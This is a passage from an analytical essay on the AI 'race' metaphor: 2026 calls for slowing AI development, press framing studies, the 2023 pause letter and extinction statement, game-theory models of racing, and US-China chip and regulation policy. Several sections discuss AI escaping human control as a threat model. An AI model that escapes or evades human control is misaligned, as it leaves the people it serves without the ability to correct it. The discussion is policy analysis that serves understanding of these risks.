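On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. If so, they were acting like the subjects in the smoke-filled room experiment, who tried to look calm in front of one another. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

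The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that it did not tell people what to do. Its message was not new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and one from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. This time Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

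Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. The public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so people were receptive to the warning. The warning may also have set off an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. The polls behind the first explanation asked about data centres and electricity bills, so they are weak evidence of how many people feared AI itself. Still, a post with little new evidence had caused more alarm than the July break-out, which had provided a good deal of it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that evidence and permission are separate.

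Amodei published his essay on September 12. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. This looks much like Grace's account, in which each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave.

They did not ask for a pause, however. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and proposed three steps:

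1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman, too, had promised to admit evaluators. Support for a slowdown had been growing before Coxon resigned. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. Coxon's post probably affected the timing and audience of the proposals more than their content.

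The agreement was narrower than it looked. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race. Warnings from these companies differed from a smoke detector's because people had reason to ask about the companies' commercial motives.

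On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still outlining principles for a possible law, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

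After September 2026, a senator or the head of a laboratory could therefore express fear of AI in public and find others doing the same, which is half of what Yudkowsky meant by an alarm. But the events of that month did not create common knowledge that it was time for any particular action, so his central claim still holds. Some of his supporting predictions were less accurate. He had expected the heads of major research groups to keep publishing articles against such fears until the end, but four of them had now endorsed a slowdown. He had also expected any general panic to concern fairly trivial dangers and to be unrelated to real progress. This panic was about extinction, and it followed real break-ins and a summer in which, according to Amodei, AI had begun to advance much faster.

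The metaphor is also misleading about the main obstacle to slowing down. A student who leaves a smoky room first risks only embarrassment, but a company that slows down first may lose its customers and its lead. An alarm that made it acceptable to be afraid would not remove that risk. Companies would need an agreement that let each of them check whether the others were complying, which is why Amodei's plan begins with evaluators.

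Amodei's case for slowing down does not depend on Yudkowsky's metaphor, and the two disagree about timing. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yudkowsky wanted work on the dangers to start in 2017, with whatever methods people could think of.

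## News coverage of AI and the open letters of 2023

An open letter published in March 2023 described AI companies as locked in an out-of-control race and called for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it that year, though Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would be premature. In May, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Both made headlines on several continents, and Britain held a summit on AI safety in November. Journalists had already been writing about an AI race for about a decade, so it is hard to judge what the letters changed without knowing what readers had seen before.

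### How often the press wrote of a race

Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted uses of the race metaphor. *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for passages that presented AI development as a contest between governments or companies, in terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". It also recorded whether the writer used the comparison to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the comparison itself. A simple word count would not distinguish criticism such as "AI is not an arms race" from other uses of the metaphor.

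Most of the passages were explanations, but a growing share tried to motivate or criticise. These were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion alongside news, than in Reuters. The Americans most often linked with passages that tried to motivate came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The number of articles about a contest rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

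The following year, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) compared the race frame, called "competition" in the paper, with three others. "Killer robots" are weapons that choose and attack targets without supervision. In a "world without work", AI replaces workers, and in an "economic gold rush" it makes the world much richer. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 news sources in the United States, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The last column of the table shows how much of each frame came from three press release distributors (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire).

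| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share | From press releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 | 30% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 | 11% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 | 45% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 | 8% |

In 2020 the race frame appeared in almost as many articles as the other three frames combined, but only slightly more than 1% of articles about AI used it. Many of the rest were financial reporting or advertised a product that happened to contain AI.

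Companies wrote much of this material themselves, as the three press-release services supplied about 43% of all the AI articles. Without those services, the gold rush would be the least common of the four frames over the whole period. The New York Times used the killer robots frame most often, in 121 articles, compared with 105 for competition and only 7 for the gold rush. Investors and newspaper readers therefore got rather different impressions of AI.

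Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign policy specialists began to write about AI in harsher terms between 2012 and 2015, and that this may have encouraged the wider public to see AI as a competition, but their dates offer little support for this. The race metaphor reached its highest share in 2015 in both studies. If it had spread from specialists to everyone else, it should have peaked later in the general press. Many of the contests were also commercial, and articles that used the metaphor mentioned Google more often than any other organisation.

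The keyword search counted an article as being about competition if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "rivalry" or "arms race". It would miss a story that ranked countries by their progress without using such a term, and it might count a report on a school's AI competition. Stories organised around a comparison had the larger effects in experiments, so the search probably missed some of the most influential articles.

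To check for omissions, the researchers read 250 AI articles and found six (2.4%) that used a frame the search had missed. At that rate, about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles without a recorded frame would have used one, compared with the 3,207 the search found. An estimate based on six articles is rough, but the frames may have been about twice as common as the table suggests.

The study also put articles that mentioned "existential risk" in its killer robots category, even if they were about superintelligence and had nothing to do with weapons. Its database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post. The study did not search for "explosion" or "takeoff", so it cannot show how often the press used either word.

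### After ChatGPT

Accounts differ on how positive AI news coverage is. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage positive and focused on economics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspaper coverage in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found more criticism than claims of hype would suggest.

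Part of the answer may be that the tone of coverage changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, published in the six months before and after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 38% to 45%, and the label for someone giving a warning became three times as common.

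Two of the researchers' annotators also read 400 danger-related sentences, half from before the release and half from after. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase concerned specific kinds of misuse, such as fraud, but mentions of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. The collection ended on May 31, 2023, two months after the pause letter and one day after the extinction statement. Some of the extra warnings were probably quotes from people who had set out to warn the public, so the figures cannot show that journalists themselves had become more alarmed.

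The alarm also partly reflected the generally negative tone of North American news. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles more often taught caution, while articles from elsewhere more often taught progress or cooperation. But North American news was more negative on other topics too. About 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of its other articles. In the other regions, 13–15% of AI articles and 15–25% of other articles were negative.

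When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this negativity, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. The adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. Even so, the adjustment is a useful corrective for anyone who uses American headlines to measure worldwide concern about AI.

A smaller study, *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in The Guardian Newspaper* (Nguyen, 2024), examined the metaphors themselves. It identified 141 metaphorical expressions in 33 articles, nearly all from 2023. Of the 103 that described AI itself, 91 presented it as human, for example as having fathers, coming of age or making false accusations. Of the 38 that described its development, 35 drew on race or war. The competitors in the race were mostly companies, as in a headline about whether Google or Microsoft would "win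 the AI chatbot race". The only explosion metaphor Nguyen quotes, that ChatGPT "exploded into public life", refers to its popularity, not to machines improving themselves.

Nguyen chose the articles by searching and then following The Guardian's suggestions, so the proportions may not hold for the newspaper as a whole. Some of the classifications are also debatable, such as counting "poem-writing AI" as a human metaphor when it could just describe what the program does.

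In Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich compares two lists of such metaphors, compiled with the help of the chatbot Claude. The 2024 list is full of oracles, wizards, assistants and Swiss army knives, while the 2025 list includes a funhouse mirror, snake oil and "theft-tech". Nerlich argues that early warnings such as "Pandora's box" let everyone imagine their own danger, while many of the newer metaphors name a particular harm that people can discuss and try to fix. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 list came from public discussion and the 2025 list from academic papers, whose writers have more reason to be critical. Few of the metaphors on either list concern speed.

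### A race as a reason to stop

The Future of Life Institute's March letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), used the most familiar metaphor in AI news, the race, to argue, unusually, for a pause. It said AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. In parallel, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

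A race normally gives people a reason to run faster. The letter instead presented the finish as dangerous for everyone, but it kept the metaphor's implication that a runner who stops alone will lose. It therefore called for a pause that was public and verifiable and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. American officials have used the same metaphor to argue for moving faster. The choice between the two policies depends on what people expect at the end of the race and whether they believe their competitors would stop too.

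The race metaphor passed into news coverage, as in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). In March the race was the argument for a pause, but no pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He used the same metaphor to explain why they had not paused, saying that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

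The letter named other technologies that society had halted, including human cloning and changes to the human germline (the genes people pass on to their children). These are weaker precedents than they appear, because no group of large companies was already selling products based on them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Replacing the fixed six-month period with these conditions removed the question of what six months would achieve.

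Warnings about an AI race could speed it up. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets and conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They identify whether to slow down or speed up as one of three main debates about the technology. They suggest that people repeating a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may drop the call for regulation, and that the prediction excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of slowing down, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one anecdote, and the study did not measure whether any message changed the pace of AI development.

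### The extinction statement and its headlines

The May statement is 22 words long. It asks the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, along with other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. It does not mention an AI race or any company, explain how extinction would happen, or propose a remedy.

The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its introduction was more than twice as long and explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* was meant to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a fire alarm, which makes it acceptable to be afraid. The short statement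 was also easy to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it without agreeing to stop anything.

Read strictly, the sentence only puts AI on a list of priorities, without implying that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill people or would do so as quickly. A risk can deserve priority because it is neglected, even if others on the list are larger. But the two examples encourage readers to think of a sudden worldwide emergency, the kind governments already have treaties and agencies to handle. A slow loss of human influence would not look much like either example.

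Headline writers equated the scale of risks that the statement had only listed together. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* is the clearest example, and Nguyen found the phrase "on the scale of a nuclear war" in The Guardian. DW, by contrast, left nuclear war out of its headline. The organisers' own announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), had already used the words "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline. It also quoted the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb.

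Critics objected to both the statement's content and the motives behind it. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker argued that it distracted the public and regulators from present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. Researchers have since tested this claim in experiments.

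### From the statement to Bletchley Park

In a newsletter published the week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised it, pointed to signs of success. It recalled that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, and noted that the Biden administration's research plan now called for work on the "existential risk" from AGI. But the administration had released that plan on May 23, a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused the change.

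The March letter came early enough to have influenced American policy, and one of its requests was partly met. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and computing clusters, which resembles the tracking the letter had called for. However, policy researchers had been discussing such measures for years, so the officials who drafted the order may have got the idea elsewhere.

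The evidence of influence is better in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the May statement online and said the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety. On June 7, eight days after the statement, Britain announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety. On October 26, shortly before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement in a speech about the dangers of AI. He clearly knew of the statement and used it to explain his policy in public.

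The 22-word statement probably did not give Sunak the idea for a summit. In April the government had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On May 24, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official summary of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. All three executives then signed the statement. They may have influenced Sunak more at that meeting than the statement did. Britain also had other reasons to host a summit, including the wish to lead in a field where the largest companies are American. It is impossible to say how much each of these influences mattered until the government's private records are open.

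The summit took place on November 1 and 2 at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked on German codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not mention extinction or call for a pause. The May statement's comparison with nuclear war might have suggested a treaty with inspectors, but the statement proposed no specific measures, so Sunak could quote it in the same speech in which he said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

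The race metaphor reached the British government separately, through the investor Ian Hogarth. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", and in June the government chose him to lead its taskforce. Officials presumably knew his views, though he also knew the industry well and had invested in many AI companies. By the time of the summit, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test the companies' models but which had no legal power to slow the companies down.

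## The race with China in American policy

A government that thinks of AI development as a race with one winner has a reason to treat every delay as a loss, including the time its own companies spend on safety tests. The pause letter of 2023 used the race metaphor to argue for stopping, but American officials have mostly used it to argue for beating China.

The race metaphor leaves open what the winner gets and where the finish line is. People who agree that the United States is racing China have answered these questions differently, and some have recommended opposite policies.

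### When the prize may be a disaster

The case for hurrying depends on the assumption that AI is like an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tested that assumption with a simple game. Two players, here the United States and China, each decide whether to build weapons. A country loses one unit by building. If one country has more weapons than the other, it takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

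| Ordinary arms race | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| **US builds** | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

The United States does better by building whatever China does. If China doesn't build, the United States gains 9 instead of 0, and if China does, it loses 1 instead of 10. China faces the same choice, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

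Grace then changed one assumption, so that if either country builds the AI, there is a 50% chance that people lose control of it and both countries lose everything.

| 50% chance of losing control | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **US builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If China builds, the United States does better by building too (−6 instead of −10), but if China holds back, the United States does better by holding back (0 instead of −1). Each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, so a false belief that the rival is building can start a race that neither side wanted.

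With these payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and do whatever its rival does if it is in between. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the research budget. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of 10, a country should be the first to build only if the risk is below about 8%. At the time, the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%.

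The 90% threshold stays the same however bad the disaster would be. The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger, so American restraint can't reduce the danger once China is building. The result therefore depends heavily on whether China is really racing. The assumption about a second builder is the game's least realistic, since a competitor close behind can make the leader careless.

In a more detailed model of Grace's, each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half of anyone's safety work also benefits the other side. A player that puts all its effort into safety cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. This is still the player's best choice in the model, because it makes the likely winner much safer, though most people would probably say the player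 should race. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, but it does show that the advice to race depends on details that its advocates seldom mention.

Grace argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Instead of an arms race, Grace pictured a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than someone else would. People often reply that companies and countries plainly are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers that they can race without good reasons, like rival cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before anyone has looked inside.

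### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the carelessness that Grace's first game leaves out. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that chooses 0.6 and wins has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

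The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. It runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, each chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity and µ is the largest possible gap in skill between teams. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

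| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every column, and in this table so does a larger number of teams. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. This weakens the case that openness will calm a race, but the teams in the model can't make agreements, and in practice rivals need information about each other to check that both are keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to leave the equilibrium.

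The percentages are only illustrations, and the model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful. Enmity is the most useful part of the model for policy, because political language can raise it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from 2025 about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. The warning was that officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it. In the model, that attitude is an enmity of 1 or more.

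Two of the three people who wrote the warning had also promoted the race. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired the commission that told Congress to win the AI competition. Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

### The official texts

China's State Council published a national plan for AI on July 20, 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" in a technology that had become "a new focus of international competition". It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target for China's core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, roughly $150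 billion at the time.

American readers could read this as a challenge, and the plan also covered defence and what it called social stability. But much of it concerned industry, health care and an ageing population. The State Council admitted that China lagged in basic theory and advanced chips, and asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable". The goals for 2030 were about leading an industry, not about reaching a point after which nobody could catch up.

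Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by a critic of the race story, dates American fears of losing to China from this plan. The race metaphor was older, but many of the earlier contests in the news were between companies, and the plan introduced a rival country. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest with China to the space race in a sponsored article. In the same year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

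Some specialists objected early to the race metaphor. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what anyone was racing towards, since machine learning is a set of methods that people use for everything from recognising images to composing music. They still thought that American leadership was essential and that China's strengths were a serious concern, but they rejected the idea that leading meant winning a race.

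The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, reported to Congress in March 2021. Its members included executives from Oracle and Amazon. The commissioners used the race metaphor with some care, writing in the summary of their *Final Report* that the contest "is not like the space race to the moon" and that AI was not a single breakthrough. They wanted the government to publicly affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they also thought the United States could compete without cutting off all technology trade or joint research.

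Schmidt and Work were blunter in their covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They told Americans to "embrace the AI competition" and wrote that "we must win" the part of it that involved China. The report recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026 and tightening export controls on chip-making equipment in coordination with allies. It also set a target of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

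In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The following month the administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, one of the most forceful steps any government had taken over AI.

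In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the explicit goal of the race by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" it. The comparison is awkward because the original Manhattan Project was a race against a German bomb, yet it continued after Allied investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

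The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opened by describing the country as a competitor in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its main proposals were to remove regulations, build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and spread American technology abroad. The vocabulary was almost the same as in 2021, but the goal of the race had changed.

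### Did officials expect a decisive lead?

The idea that a short lead in AI could become decisive came from the dispute over takeoff, and it became a powerful reason to keep chips from China. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The doctrine assumes that the winner will be able to control the AI it has built, an assumption that Grace changed in the second table.

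Some evidence suggests that these ideas reached the officials behind the 2022 controls. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, a member of Schmidt's commission who had studied existential risk at the Oxford institute where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both took technology posts in the White House. The commissioners had also written that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", a mild version of the feedback argument.

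This shows that at least one of those involved almost certainly knew the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument decided the policy. Transformer describes fear of AGI as part of the reason for Biden's chip strategy, but dates the spread of "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" among policymakers to the period after ChatGPT. The controls came out before that, in October 2022. The Commerce Department justified them by pointing to weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, which would have been reason enough for an official who had never heard of an intelligence explosion. A "first-mover advantage" is also a far weaker idea than a decisive strategic advantage, and China's State Council had used the same phrase in 2017 for an industrial plan.

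The case is stronger for later policy. The Biden administration tightened the chip rules in 2023 and again in its last weeks, when AGI was a common topic in Washington. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". During those years the foundation Open Philanthropy, which worried about catastrophic risks from AI, funded CSET, the RAND Corporation and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication has no obvious motive to exaggerate this influence in its article.

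Even so, policymakers can be obsessed with China without believing in fast takeoff. To show by Jacobs's standard that this belief caused the chip restrictions, historians would need records of officials weighing how large an AGI lead might be when they chose which chips to restrict. Judging by the public evidence, the expectation of a decisive lead probably strengthened a policy that had begun for more ordinary military reasons.

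### Two finish lines

The change of government is the clearest test of the metaphor's influence, because Trump's officials kept the race metaphor but reversed much of the chip policy. Many of them did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the combination of chips, software and models that other countries build on.

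| | AGI is the finish line | Market share is the finish line |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | A lead that rivals may never close | Customers, revenue and control of standards |
| A Chinese company that buys American chips | A rival moving closer to the line | A customer who depends on American suppliers |
| Favoured chip policy | Deny them | Sell them |
| Main danger of that policy | China learns to make its own | China uses them to catch up |
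| Prominent supporters | Biden's officials, Anthropic | David Sacks, Nvidia |

People on both sides can cite the same events. In a debate on chip controls reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, who had said that money was never its problem but that bans on advanced chips were, which suggests that the controls work. But according to a 2025 essay in Phenomenal World, the controls were at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both may be true over different periods. Controls can hold a rival back for years while giving it a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so they make most sense to someone who expects the race to end before that industry is ready. Someone who expects competition to last for decades has more reason to keep selling chips to China.

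Each company's view of how America wins the race largely fits its commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, called the export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic sells access to models that compete with Chinese ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for tighter controls. Both companies may be sincere, but they use the same metaphor to recommend different policies, so the metaphor can't explain their disagreement.

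American policy has moved towards allowing more chip exports. The administration announced that it would roll back Biden's last and broadest chip rule, and later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing to AGI.

### A reason not to regulate

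If any delay means losing the race to China, then any rule that slows an American company helps China. Technology executives have used this argument since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors.

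In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for serious dangers before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people would use them. He may also have had the race with China in mind, but the veto is not good evidence that the slogan worked.

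The industry used the same language more widely after Trump returned to office. OpenAI's reply to the administration's request for advice on its Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race and warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favoured the industry's agenda.

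The industry's largest legislative target was state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a striking exception to the pattern described by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who told Transformer that in Washington one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The Action Plan then discouraged states from regulating, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not itself repeal them. These efforts had not stopped states from legislating by September 2026, when the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI issued their joint statement about that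 summer's break-ins.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that national security matters most, and asks whether deregulation provides it. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument:

- A lead gained by moving faster will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
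- Regulation slows companies down a great deal. Abiri answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and points to research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness.
- The extra speed is worth the extra danger. Abiri argues that it makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually the release of AI that nobody can control.

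The first reply is strong against someone who wants market share, because a competitor who catches up within months can win back customers. It is weaker against someone who expects an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* were widely read in Washington, argued that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly. On that view, a 2% gap is a reason to hurry. The strength of the second reply depends on the law. A company might complete the tests in a bill like SB 1047 while preparing a model for release, but a six-month halt in training would delay the company by six months.

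### Whether China is racing

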